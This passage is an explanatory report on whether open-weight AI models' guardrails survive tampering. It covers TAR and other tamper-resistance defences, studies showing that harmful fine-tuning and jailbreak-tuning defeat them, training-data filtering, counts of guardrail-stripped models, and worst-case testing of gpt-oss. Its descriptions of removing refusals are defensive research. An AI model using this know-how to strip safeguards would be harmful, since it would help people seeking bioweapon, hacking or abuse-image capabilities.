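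AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had ever measured. With a lag of six or seven months, open-weight models would reach that level in October or November. AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its figures whether open-weight models would match those jumps, but defenders who were counting on a longer delay should probably assume that they have no preparation time left.

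## Attempts to make open-weight guardrails hard to remove

Since nobody can recall a model after release, researchers have looked for guardrails that survive the owner's attempts to remove them. Most of this work changes how the developer trains the model before publishing it, so that later tampering fails or ruins the model. Some developers instead keep dangerous material out of the training data, so the model has less dangerous knowledge to begin with. Excluding material has held up much better in tests, but it works for only some kinds of danger.

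Researchers usually measure a model's tamper-resistance by how many steps of fine-tuning its guardrails withstand. Each step runs a batch of examples through the model and slightly adjusts its weights. A few steps can be enough to undo ordinary refusal training.

### Training against simulated tampering

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, makes a temporary copy and tampers with the copy by fine-tuning it for 64 steps. The developer then measures how unsafe the copy is and adjusts the original model so that the same tampering would have less effect. A second adjustment keeps the original good at ordinary tasks. In the main experiments, the researchers repeated this process 750 times, varying the simulated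 attacks.

In simplified notation, the training looks for the weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

λ₁ · E[ S(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · N(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after simulated tampering, and S is a penalty that is low if the tampered model is still safe. E is the average over many simulated attacks. N is a penalty for getting worse at ordinary tasks, and the two λs set how much each part counts. Without N, a developer could minimise the sum by filling the weights with random numbers, which would leave nothing for an attacker to recover but make the model useless.

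The choice of S mattered a lot. When the researchers trained the model to maximize the attacker's error, simulated attackers struggled for a few steps and then recovered. Training the tampered copy to be as uncertain as possible about the next word held back the simulated attacker for the whole run.

In the main experiments, the researchers tried to remove expert knowledge of three subjects from Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. They measured how much knowledge remained with multiple-choice questions on topics close to weapons development, where guessing scores 25%. They then attacked the protected models in up to 26 ways, each for 500 steps by default.

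| Subject | Score without TAR | With TAR, before tampering | With TAR, after tampering | General knowledge without TAR | General knowledge with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

With the best of the other safeguards, the biology score rose back to 61.3%, so TAR looked like a big improvement. Tamirisa and colleagues claimed it resisted hundreds of fine-tuning steps. But general-knowledge scores fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a large loss for a developer whose model has to compete with unprotected ones.

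TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, jailbreak prompts got harmful answers from the TAR model 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

### Self-destructing models

A self-destructing model is one trained to lose its general abilities if someone fine-tunes it for harm. The attacker may remove the refusals but ends up with a useless model.

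Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, describe three versions. The first simulates a single step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the resulting model to produce a fixed error message in normal conversation. The second arranges the weights so that making the model better at harmful tasks also makes it worse at ordinary ones. The third teaches the model to answer dangerous questions with fluent but irrelevant text, in the hope that undoing this habit will also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

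A self-destructing model resembles the proposed AI chips that would blow their own fuses when someone opens them. However, an attacker who ruins a model can try again from the original file, without having to replace a $30,000 chip. Self-destruction therefore helps only if nearly every attempt fails or each attempt is expensive, and fine-tuning a small model is cheap.

### Why the early results looked better than they were

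Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-tested TAR and another defence, RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. RepNoise tries to turn a model's internal representation of harmful material into random noise. Its creators had reported that a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues tested each defence on its creators' released models, using only the kind of attack it was supposed to withstand.

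The first change in the re-test was simply to run each attack five times with different random choices, such as the order of the training examples. The TAR paper had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and a third recovered only part of the biology knowledge, with a score of about 45%. In the re-test, the best of the five runs scored above 60% for each of the three attacks, not far below the unprotected model. For RepNoise, the worst run in two of the three settings tested produced a model about as harmful as one with no defence.

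The original figures weren't wrong, since they were within the range that Qi and colleagues found, but a single run is weak evidence of how well a guardrail resists an attacker who can keep trying. If one attempt succeeds 30% of the time, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 83% of the time, and the owner of a downloaded model can make all five in private.

Attacks also became more reliable when the testers used standard training software instead of the creators' own, or slightly changed the training settings. The first public version of TAR failed even without fine-tuning. Its biology score rose from about 25% to more than 45% when the testers put the questions in the model's usual chat format. A later version fixed this but became too cautious about harmless biology.

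Averaging the TAR results also made the defence look stronger. The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps and reported an average over 28 attacks. Twenty of those were variations of one method on one dataset, and only two were of the type that both teams found could defeat TAR. An owner who wants the forbidden knowledge will use whichever attack works, so the worst result is more informative than the average.

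The most damaging finding was that two defences, TAR and RepNoise, had hidden dangerous knowledge instead of removing it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model on text chosen because it did not contain the forbidden biology, and the model regained much of that knowledge anyway. RepNoise largely failed after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. Harmless text can't teach a model dangerous facts, so the models must still have contained them. A low score on a set of questions can't show whether knowledge has been removed or only hidden.

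Qi and colleagues want developers to specify which attacks a defence can resist, as makers of safes do. A TL-15 rating, for example, means only that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. They accept that defences such as TAR may make attacks harder in some cases.

### TamperBench

The creators of each defence had chosen their own tests, so the defences were almost impossible to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) applies a common test to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 with an added defence. It covers nine kinds of tampering: two kinds of harmless fine-tuning, six of harmful fine-tuning, and one attack on the model's internal activity that leaves its weights unchanged. For each model and attack, the researchers tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result.

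The main metric, which runs from 0 to 1, measures whether the model complied with a harmful request and how specific and convincing its answer was. A second metric, the score on 560 difficult general-knowledge questions, is used to confirm that the model still works. A result counted only if this score fell by no more than a tenth. Without that condition, some attacks produced models that would answer any request but got few of the general-knowledge questions right. In one case the score fell from 59% to 18%.

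For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74. The most severe attack was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with a jailbreak. It ranked first for 14 models and averaged 0.84. Plain harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 when it could change all the weights and 0.81 in a lighter form. The other three harmful methods averaged between 0.76 and 0.79, and the attack on internal activity had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The differences are small, so an attacker would lose little by using the plainest method.

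TAR did best among the defended models, lowering the worst result from 0.88 to about 0.76. But even before any tampering, the TAR model scored about 18% for general knowledge, against about 45% for the same model without TAR. Most of that gap came from wrong answers, and some came from failing to give answers in the requested format. TAR therefore appears to reduce the model's abilities considerably more than it did in its creators' tests, which used easier questions.

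Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Two almost destroyed the Llama models' general knowledge, yet the models were still highly harmful after tampering. Larger models were no safer. Under one attack, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 reached a harmfulness score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

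The defences did better against weaker tampering. In one test, the researchers limited the attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of the training examples harmful. After they adjusted its settings, a defence called Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. A business could cause similar tampering by accident if a few bad examples were mixed into the documents it used to adapt a model. Preventing such accidents may be the most realistic use for these defences at present.

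### What happens when the attacker keeps training

Zloczower and colleagues tested whether a defence that works at first will keep working if the attacker keeps fine-tuning. They surveyed fifteen defences and tried six of them, including two of the self-destructing kind, on four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each protected model on 9,000 harmful examples, going through the set three times, for a total of 3,375 steps. They did this at three training speeds, for 72 runs in all.

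All 72 models were more harmful at the end than at the start, with an average rise of 0.372 on a 0-to-1 scale like TamperBench's. On Llama 3.1 at the fastest speed, the defences made almost no difference after three passes through the data: the six protected models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected model finished at 0.528.

Zloczower and colleagues attribute this to the order in which the two sides act. The developer must choose a defence before release, and the attacker then decides how long to train. Each of the fifteen defences assumes some limit on what the attacker will do. Some, for example, protect the model against small changes to its weights, and others against a short simulated attack, like TAR's 64 steps. Nothing keeps the protection in place once an attacker exceeds that limit, so simulating longer attacks would help only until someone trained for even longer.

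There were exceptions. A defence called VAA kept one model's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout, but that model started with a capability score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the unprotected version. In some other runs, the attacker recovered the harmful behaviour but lost some general ability. One self-destructing model kept most of its capability, which fell from 0.574 to 0.501, while its harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521.

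The study used one set of harmful examples and ran each combination once, so the exact figures could change. It also left out TAR, although TAR was among the fifteen defences surveyed and shares their limitation. The broad result still seems convincing because the attack was so simple and did not try to exploit weaknesses in particular defences. Evaluators have started to adjust, and *TamperTest*, another testing framework, monitors a model throughout fine-tuning rather than only before and after, as traditional tests do.

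Tests in 2026 also found weaknesses that can be exploited without retraining. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reported large increases in harmful answers from models, including one with a self-destructing safeguard.

### Removing knowledge before training

The trouble with these defences may be that the knowledge stays in the model. A developer could instead try to keep it out from the start by filtering the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data without text related to biological threats.

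Their filter has two stages. The first checks each document for words from a list of specialised terms, which another AI model had compiled from about 24,000 scientific documents. More than 90% of the data contains fewer than two of these terms and passes. In the second stage, a small AI model checks the rest and selects which documents to remove. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The researchers also tried a stricter version that skipped the second stage and removed every document the first had flagged, about 8% of those in the main phase of training.

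The filtered models scored much lower on questions about biological threats, with no clear loss of general ability. A model could score 46% on the standard question set by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model couldn't compare the answers, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

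O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of biology text, more than ten times as much as the best defences that developers add after the main training could resist. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, the test that TAR and RepNoise had failed, did not restore the knowledge.

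An attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject, which takes suitable text and much more training than unlocking knowledge hidden in a model. This is still not very expensive for a model of this size. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost less than $150 at $4 an hour per chip. A well-funded organisation could spend thousands of times as much, and the experiment doesn't show what that would achieve.

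Filtering did not work as a safeguard when the prompt contained the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions, each easy for a non-expert to answer after reading the summary of a specific scientific paper, and the filtered models did well when given that summary. So filtering removes facts from a model's memory but not its ability to use them when they are in the prompt. Adding a second defence, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics, helped, but no combination worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

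How serious this is depends on how easily people can find the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a web search turns it up, the person could have read it without the model. But a capable model can also explain a paper to someone who doesn't understand it, or combine information from several papers. The questions in this test were deliberately easy, so they don't measure how useful that kind of help would be.

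A developer can add TAR to a finished model, but filtering its training data would require repeating the most expensive part of training. The experiment also used models far less capable than the leading ones, so it is unclear how well the results apply to those. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from related material that the filter left in.

### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot tried something similar on Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the most capable open-weight models. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report, the company removed data related to cybersecurity from the model's training text and from the practice tasks on which it learns by trial and error.

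Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws in a controlled environment. A version without the removals scored 90.5%. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, scored 33%, according to Constantin.

The removals therefore doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Without them, its score would have been 57.5 points higher than the previous model's. With them, it was still 48 points higher, so the removals eliminated about a sixth of the improvement in hacking. InternetUA quotes Moonshot as saying that it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would extend the absolute limit of AI's hacking abilities. A model can meet that standard and still be much more dangerous than the open-weight model it replaces.

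The comparison with *Deep Ignorance* has limits. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and that most of the differences come from later training. If so, the removals could not have taken out anything the base had already learned. The 81% score is also for the model as Moonshot trained it. It doesn't measure how quickly an owner could recover the missing 9.5 points by fine-tuning the model on hacking material, which matters most for a published model.

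### Why skills are harder to withhold than facts

Even a new base model would probably have learned a lot about hacking from the data left after filtering. Knowledge of a particular pathogen appears in fairly few documents, which tend to use unusual words that a filter can look for. Hacking, however, draws heavily on ordinary programming. To fix a flaw, a developer has to understand what it would let somebody do, so text that teaches a model to repair software also teaches it something about breaking software. A filter strict enough to remove all of this text would make the model bad at programming, and programming is one of the main things customers want from it.

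A model that learns to plan, test its ideas and recover from mistakes on harmless tasks can use the same skills on harmful ones. According to Maier, Moonshot gave Kimi K3.1 Pro much more trial-and-error training than its predecessor, across hundreds of kinds of task. The extra training may explain much of the rise from 33% to 81%, although Moonshot's figures don't separate the causes.

A filtered model can also make up for missing knowledge more easily in hacking than in biology. In the biology test, somebody had to find the right paper and put it in the prompt. A model attacking a computer system can get much of the information it needs from the target, by reading the program's code or trying things and seeing how the system responds. If its general skills are good, it may not need to have memorised much about the target.

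Withholding a skill from a model also withholds it from defenders. Companies use the same skills as criminals to find flaws in their own software first, and Moonshot argues that open-weight models can improve security by letting more organisations check theirs. But few people outside specialised laboratories need detailed knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous, so a developer can leave that out and few users would miss it.

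Filtering should work best on information that is rare, hard to find elsewhere and of little use to ordinary customers, which describes some of biology but very little of hacking. The division between the two isn't exact, since making a biological weapon also takes practical laboratory skills and some hacking depends on obscure facts about a particular product.

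## How bypasses spread from experts to everyone else

Removing the guardrails from an open-weight model takes at least a little skill, but using a copy that somebody else has altered takes almost none. Many of the earlier bypasses spread similarly. A specialist defeated the control, somebody turned the result into a program, a key or a finished copy, and people who couldn't have done the original work used it. DeCSS let people copy DVDs without understanding encryption, and mining software let people recover the speed of Nvidia's cards without understanding the limiter.

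The specialist who first bypasses a control often has no interest in the misuse that follows. *Copyright and DRM*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* (2020), describes hobbyists who removed copy protection from software for sport and competed to publish the unprotected version first. Even paying customers often used these versions, because they were easier to back up and generally more reliable.

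Sometimes a bypass doesn't spread beyond experts. Nobody seems to have turned the 2026 breach of the Xbox One into something that ordinary owners can use.

### The darknet hypothesis

The classic account of this process is *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (Biddle, England and colleagues, 2002), by four Microsoft engineers. People now use "darknet" mostly for hidden websites, but the engineers meant all the ways of sharing copied works, from file-sharing networks to friends swapping discs. They made three assumptions:

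1. Some users will be able to get any widely distributed work in a form that they can copy.
2. Users will copy it if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link those users.

If all three are true, anything popular will eventually leak despite copy protection. Only a few experts have to defeat the protection, and then other people can share the copies without their help. Stronger protection may delay the first unprotected copy, but it doesn't slow sharing after that.

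Biddle and colleagues called a system weak if it was "break once, break everywhere", meaning that a method that defeated one player would defeat every player of the same type. CSS was their main example. In a strong system, what an attacker learns from one unit doesn't help defeat others.

The effect of a bypass also depends on how well people are connected. If owners belong to small, isolated groups, each group needs its own expert, so even a weak control can work well. In 1981, Anderson worked for a company whose stock-control software displayed a fault message every few months that made the customer phone for a password. A customer who understood the trick could easily have defeated it, but the person who saw the message was usually a junior clerk, who phoned. The internet has since made it much easier for such a clerk to find somebody else's solution.

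The hypothesis covers goods sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people. Biddle and colleagues excluded military and industrial secrets, which few people hold. Advanced DNA synthesizers fall in between, since they are commercial products but may have only a few dozen owners.

### Streaming, online accounts and locked machines

Later experience has mostly confirmed the first assumption. At the start of 2007, EFF cited the early defeat of AACS, Blu-ray's copy protection, as confirmation, and unprotected copies of new streaming series still appear within hours of release.

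The engineers' commercial advice has also held up well. They argued that protection makes a legal copy less useful than a pirated one, so sellers would have to compete on convenience and low cost. EFF wrote that people might remember 2008 as the year online music went DRM-free. Anderson describes how power in music and film then passed from companies like EMI and Universal to others like Apple, Spotify and Netflix, whose services many people find easier than piracy.

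But online accounts also gave sellers a kind of control that the hypothesis doesn't cover well. According to Biddle and colleagues, sharing needs a supply of new works, a network to carry them, devices that can play them, a way to search and somewhere to store them. A company that runs part of its software on its own servers cuts off the supply, because no customer ever has a complete copy to share. Anderson writes that the issue of copy protection "goes away" once companies sell software this way, by subscription. A company that hosts an AI model has the same advantage. The Xbox One's lock restricted the devices instead of the supply, so people could share copied games but had no public way to run them on the console.

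The engineers' prediction that schemes to put watermark detectors in consumers' machines were "doomed to failure" looks too strong. They based it partly on the argument that a device with a detector is less useful than a competing device without one. But manufacturers have been installing one such detector, for banknotes, for more than twenty years. The engineers had music and films in mind, which huge numbers of people want to copy. Very few people want to copy a banknote, so the second assumption hardly applies.

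Their reasoning may fit gun-part detectors better, especially if false alarms annoy honest owners. They warned that people could simply replace a software detector, and that a hardware detector would soon be out of date, although customers expect to keep their machines for years.

### What has to travel

A key is the easiest kind of bypass to share because it fits in a text message. Programs are almost as easy to share, but some unlock far more than others. DeCSS could decrypt nearly every protected DVD, whereas a crack for a PC game works only on that game. Crackers have to start again with each new release, which gives the protection company another chance to stop them.

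A modified AI model is a much larger file. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found that the most common size for a repository of such models was 15.8 gigabytes, which takes about 20 minutes to download at 100 megabits per second. A model like Kimi K3, at 2.8 terabytes, would take about two and a half days. The recipient also needs a computer that can run the model.

Physical parts spread far more slowly because somebody has to make, ship and fit each one, and the thousandth costs almost as much as the first. Biddle and colleagues observed that copying physical objects was usually uneconomic on a small scale, and that police and courts could stop it on a large scale.

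Hands-on skill is the hardest thing to pass on. An expert can publish a video of a delicate operation on a chip, but each viewer still has to practise and may ruin some equipment, so people have a strong incentive to turn skill into software. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found experienced users on underground forums teaching newcomers how to set up AI models for crime and sharing scripts and tools that did some of the work.

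| Case | Who can reuse a bypass | Can an update close it? | Time to reach ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote detection in image software | Anyone with a computer and printer | Only for users who install the update | Press reports of easy workarounds by January 2004, around the launch |
| DVDs (CSS) | Anyone with a computer | No, because old players could not read the new discs | About 3 years |
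| Blu-ray (AACS) | Anyone with a computer | For new discs, until the next leak | About a year |
| PC games (Denuvo) | Anyone with a gaming PC, one game at a time | Not for copies already shared | Days to months; for many games in 2026, the day of release |
| Nvidia's mining limiter | Any owner of an affected card | Mainly on new cards | Under 3 weeks for the first version, about a year for full removal of the second |
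| Xbox One (original model) | People with skill and equipment | No | Had not reached them after 12 years |
| Gun-part detection in 3D printers | Probably any owner of a compatible printer | Only if the owner accepts it | No law in force yet |
| Screening in DNA synthesizers | Perhaps owners of the same model | Probably, if the machine needs a server's approval | Not known |
| Open-weight AI models | Anyone with a suitable computer | No | Not measured, but thousands of modified copies were public by 2025 |

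Every bypass in the table that is known to have reached ordinary users spread as data or simple instructions. The Xbox One bypass, the only one that required work on each machine, did not reach them. However, this is a single case, and demand for an Xbox One bypass was unusually weak.

### Counting models without guardrails

Modified AI models are unusually easy to count because people publish most of them on one site, Hugging Face. Sokhansanj searched it for terms that people use to label such models and, by 9 September 2025, had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts. The repositories had at least 43.1 million downloads in total, though about a tenth of them had no download figures. They were a small part of the site, which held more than two million models, and one popular unmodified model alone had 38.4 million downloads.

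To check whether models labeled as modified had really lost their guardrails, Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of them and to five ordinary models. The modified models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for the ordinary ones. The labels therefore seem fairly reliable, although the search also included terms for role-play, so it may have picked up some models made for other purposes.

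Lin and colleagues identified unrestricted models by how they were made instead of by their labels. A model made from an unrestricted one, or trained on data without refusals, is probably unrestricted. They used software to trace these connections and classed 11,598 of 17,104 models as unrestricted. All 84 that they checked at random were. But their total includes models that never had guardrails, among them the most popular model in the study, which had more than 19 million downloads. The higher total therefore doesn't show that more people were removing guardrails.

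The newest count is *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the AI security company 10a Labs (2026). Its researchers used an AI model to sort 17,727 candidate repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and kept 12,360. These included 3,471 original modified models and 8,164 repackaged copies, about 2.4 for each original. Most of the rest combined several models. Nobody checked the sorting by hand, so the exact figures are uncertain.

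Repackaging usually means compressing a model so that it runs on an ordinary computer. Only 24% of the accounts that made modified models also repackaged them, and three accounts produced 52% of the copies. Biddle and colleagues similarly observed in 2002 that a tiny fraction of users supplied most of the files on a popular sharing network, which they thought made the network vulnerable to legal action. Today, removing a busy account may slow the supply of new model copies. One of the three biggest accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that copies of its models persist elsewhere.

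Removing guardrails has also become much easier. Until November 2025, it took a working knowledge of how models operate internally. Then a free program automated it, and the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338. The program accounted for a little over half of these, so other methods must have produced around 150 a month, also more than before, unless many people used the program without saying so. More capable base models may explain some of the growth.

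WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, describes the same change. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that anyone with a $400 laptop could now do what had been a job for a senior data scientist.

Ease of use may matter even more than the number of models. 10a Labs found 1,643 public applications that used or recommended modified models. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, and at least 140 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, months before the automated program and around the time a popular single-command method of installing models matured. Some of these applications are chatbots inside messaging apps, so their users don't have to download a model.

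### What downloads do not show

Download counts are a poor estimate of how many people use a model. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open language models, explains that automated systems and repeated downloads inflate the counts, especially for small models. Counts can also be too low, because a company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. The report still found that downloads correlate strongly with the other available usage data.

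*Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular on Hugging Face, removed the 670 most-downloaded models to test whether a few extreme figures were distorting its results. The results changed very little. Download counts therefore seem good enough for comparing models' popularity, but 43 million downloads could have come from far fewer than 43 million people.

Downloads are even weaker evidence of harm, because the developer can't see whether someone wants a modified model to write a violent novel, study malware or plan a crime. WYSU describes the evidence of misuse as anecdotal, and mentions legitimate uses such as security research and simulating possible terrorist attacks.

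Applications provide somewhat better evidence because their descriptions usually include their purpose. 10a Labs classed 25% of the applications it found as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Lin and colleagues found 52 web services that ran on unrestricted models, many of them for sexual role-play, and one of these reportedly had more than 14,000 active users. These studies show that people misuse such models, but not how much harm those people would have done without the models.

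### From one success to sixty

An example with invented numbers shows how much sharing matters. Suppose 100 owners of a device want to misuse it. If 1% of them can defeat the control on their own, one succeeds. If somebody publishes a bypass that 60% of them can find and use, 60 succeed. The control is still just as hard for one person to defeat alone, so a laboratory test of its strength would not reveal the difference.

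The person who publishes the bypass may well be one of the other 999,900 owners. If one owner in 100,000 is able and willing to publish a bypass, a million owners will include about ten of them. A product with 92 owners would probably have none, unless its buyers were far more skilled than average, as laboratories could easily be.

How bad it is for a bypass to spread depends on the harm. Some harms, such as forged banknotes or pirated films, add up case by case, so limiting successes to one instead of sixty prevents about 98% of the damage.

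Harms that add up can still be terrible for each victim. *Unmoderated by Design* (AI Forensics, 2026) found that 73% of monitored requests to image tools hosted on Hugging Face were sexual, and that 83% of those, or about 61% of all requests, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. The tools ran on a website rather than on the users' own computers, and a request doesn't prove that the tool produced the image. But a control that misses some images still spares the people in the images it prevents.

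For a potentially catastrophic harm like an engineered pandemic, the chance that anybody succeeds matters most. If each of the 100 misusers independently has a 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. With the shared bypass, it is practically 100%. To bring the chance of any success down to 1%, the control would have to stop all but about one attempt in 10,000.

Defeating the control is rarely the last obstacle. Suppose only one in 100 people who defeat it could complete the remaining steps, such as turning DNA into a working virus. The chance of a catastrophe would then be about 1% without the shared bypass and 45% with it. An imperfect control can therefore be very valuable against catastrophic harm, provided other obstacles remain and nobody shares an easy way around it. The chance without a shared bypass is probably higher than 1%, because someone who can defeat a control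 alone may also be better than average at the remaining steps.

Counts of modified models are more useful for judging cumulative harms, which tend to grow with the number of users, than for judging the risk of a catastrophe. One download by a sufficiently capable person could be enough for a catastrophe, so it matters more whether any public model can provide serious help. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot study that found almost no guardrails in modified open-weight models. It also raises the question of whether a developer should release a model that has dangerous abilities and lacks robust guardrails.

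## What the record implies for AI safeguards

The controls that lasted in other products mostly had help from outside the device. Central banks print a mark on banknotes that machines can detect, and shops check the notes again. A streaming company's server approves each film before it plays. Owners of old DNA synthesizers must keep buying reagents. A developer that publishes an AI model's weights gives up most of this help, so experience with other products is a better guide to which AI safeguards will fail than to which will work.

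### How far the comparison holds

A harmful request to an AI model carries no mark that identifies it as harmful. The closest equivalent is the specialised vocabulary of some dangerous subjects, but a developer can use this only before release, when choosing the training text.

A downloaded model also runs without approval or supplies from its developer. Some harms still face a second check outside the model. Someone with instructions for making a virus still needs DNA, equipment and laboratory skill, and an attack on a computer network works only if the network still has the flaw it exploits. But a fake sexual image does damage as soon as somebody shares it. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

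The comparison also leaves out much of the case for open-weight models. A model that finds software flaws is useful to the people who fix them, but a copier that reproduces banknotes does not help shopkeepers avoid counterfeits. The danger of releasing a model also depends on which models people can already download.

A printer's abilities are fairly fixed, but people keep finding ways to make an existing model more capable. Casper and colleagues note that a little further training, or letting a model reason for longer, can raise its abilities well above the advertised level. A release that seemed safe may therefore seem less safe a year later, when the developer can't withdraw it.

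### Testing a model with its guardrails removed

Because owners can remove a model's refusals, a developer has to test the model without them to know what it is releasing. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but could not build an equivalent model from scratch.

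The researchers first trained a copy of the model until it refused almost no unsafe requests, while keeping its general abilities. They then tried to make one version as good as possible at biology, with web search, and another at hacking, with 264 practice challenges. They compared the results with other open-weight models and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it meaningfully helps novices create a known biological threat.

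Testing a model with its refusals in place can be misleading. The ordinary gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long-answer questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. The altered version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. In a separate test, the altered version still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered version of gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower than o3 on the others. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss.

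The hacking training barely helped. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues mostly blame general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon. Developers have been working to fix those weaknesses for ordinary customers, so this reassuring result was unlikely to last. Within a year, Kimi K3 had completed a simulated attack on a company network, though in a different test.

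OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the study and concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level in biology, chemistry or hacking, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company then released the weights.

In March 2026 Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. A second followed in July, when Thinking Machines released Inkling. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes internal tests, tests by four outside organisations, and a study of versions trained to comply with harmful requests. The company found that these versions gave no help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons beyond what existing open-weight models give. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company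 was holding back the weights of a smaller model, Inkling-Small, until testing was complete. The company has since released them.

This seems to have been a weaker test than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes training its models to comply, but not training them to be as dangerous as possible. It also gives no scores, so outsiders can't judge how close the results were. Willison (2026) wrote in *Inkling* that the documentation released with the model was much shorter than usual for an American AI company.

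Even a thorough test can miss abilities that a more skilled attacker would find. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and their tools basic. A developer can allow for this by setting a stricter limit for open-weight models than for hosted ones, as Z.ai and Concordia AI recommend in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They also recommend repeating the relevant tests whenever the training data, the tools or the planned form of release changes.

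Comparing each model with its predecessors creates a different problem, because small increases add up. If a developer may release anything that scores no more than three points above the best public model, ten releases can raise the best score by 30 points without anyone breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should also consider absolute risk. A fixed limit would stop the gradual rise if developers didn't raise it when a competitor's model passed it.

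### Staged and hosted access

A developer can also widen access gradually and monitor the effects. Thinking Machines suggests letting trusted defenders use a new model first, so they can find and fix weaknesses. Vetted researchers could study its internal workings under controlled conditions. The public would then get monitored access through the developer's servers, and the developer would release the weights only if the evidence supported it.

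Hosted fine-tuning is a useful intermediate stage, because customers can adapt the model while the provider keeps the weights and can close accounts. Thinking Machines says this provides most of the benefits of openness. The company sells such a service, so it has a commercial reason to think so. The claim is plausible for a business that mainly wants a model to learn its terminology, but less so for a hospital that can't send patient records to an outside company.

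Releasing a model in stages may achieve little if a competitor publishes a similar one the next month. But only a few companies make open-weight models near the frontier, and even a few months' delay gives defenders time to prepare. Thinking Machines adds that the stages have to move quickly enough for the lessons from each one to remain relevant.

Some proposals would restrict the release of the most capable models. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, expects that some weights might eventually be available only to verified users for approved purposes. This would keep casual misusers out at first, but a single leak could make the weights public. If 500 organisations each had a 0.5% chance of leaking their copy, the chance of at least one leak would be about 92%. Hosting the model avoids giving out copies, so it is much safer for abilities that the developer never wants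 to become public.

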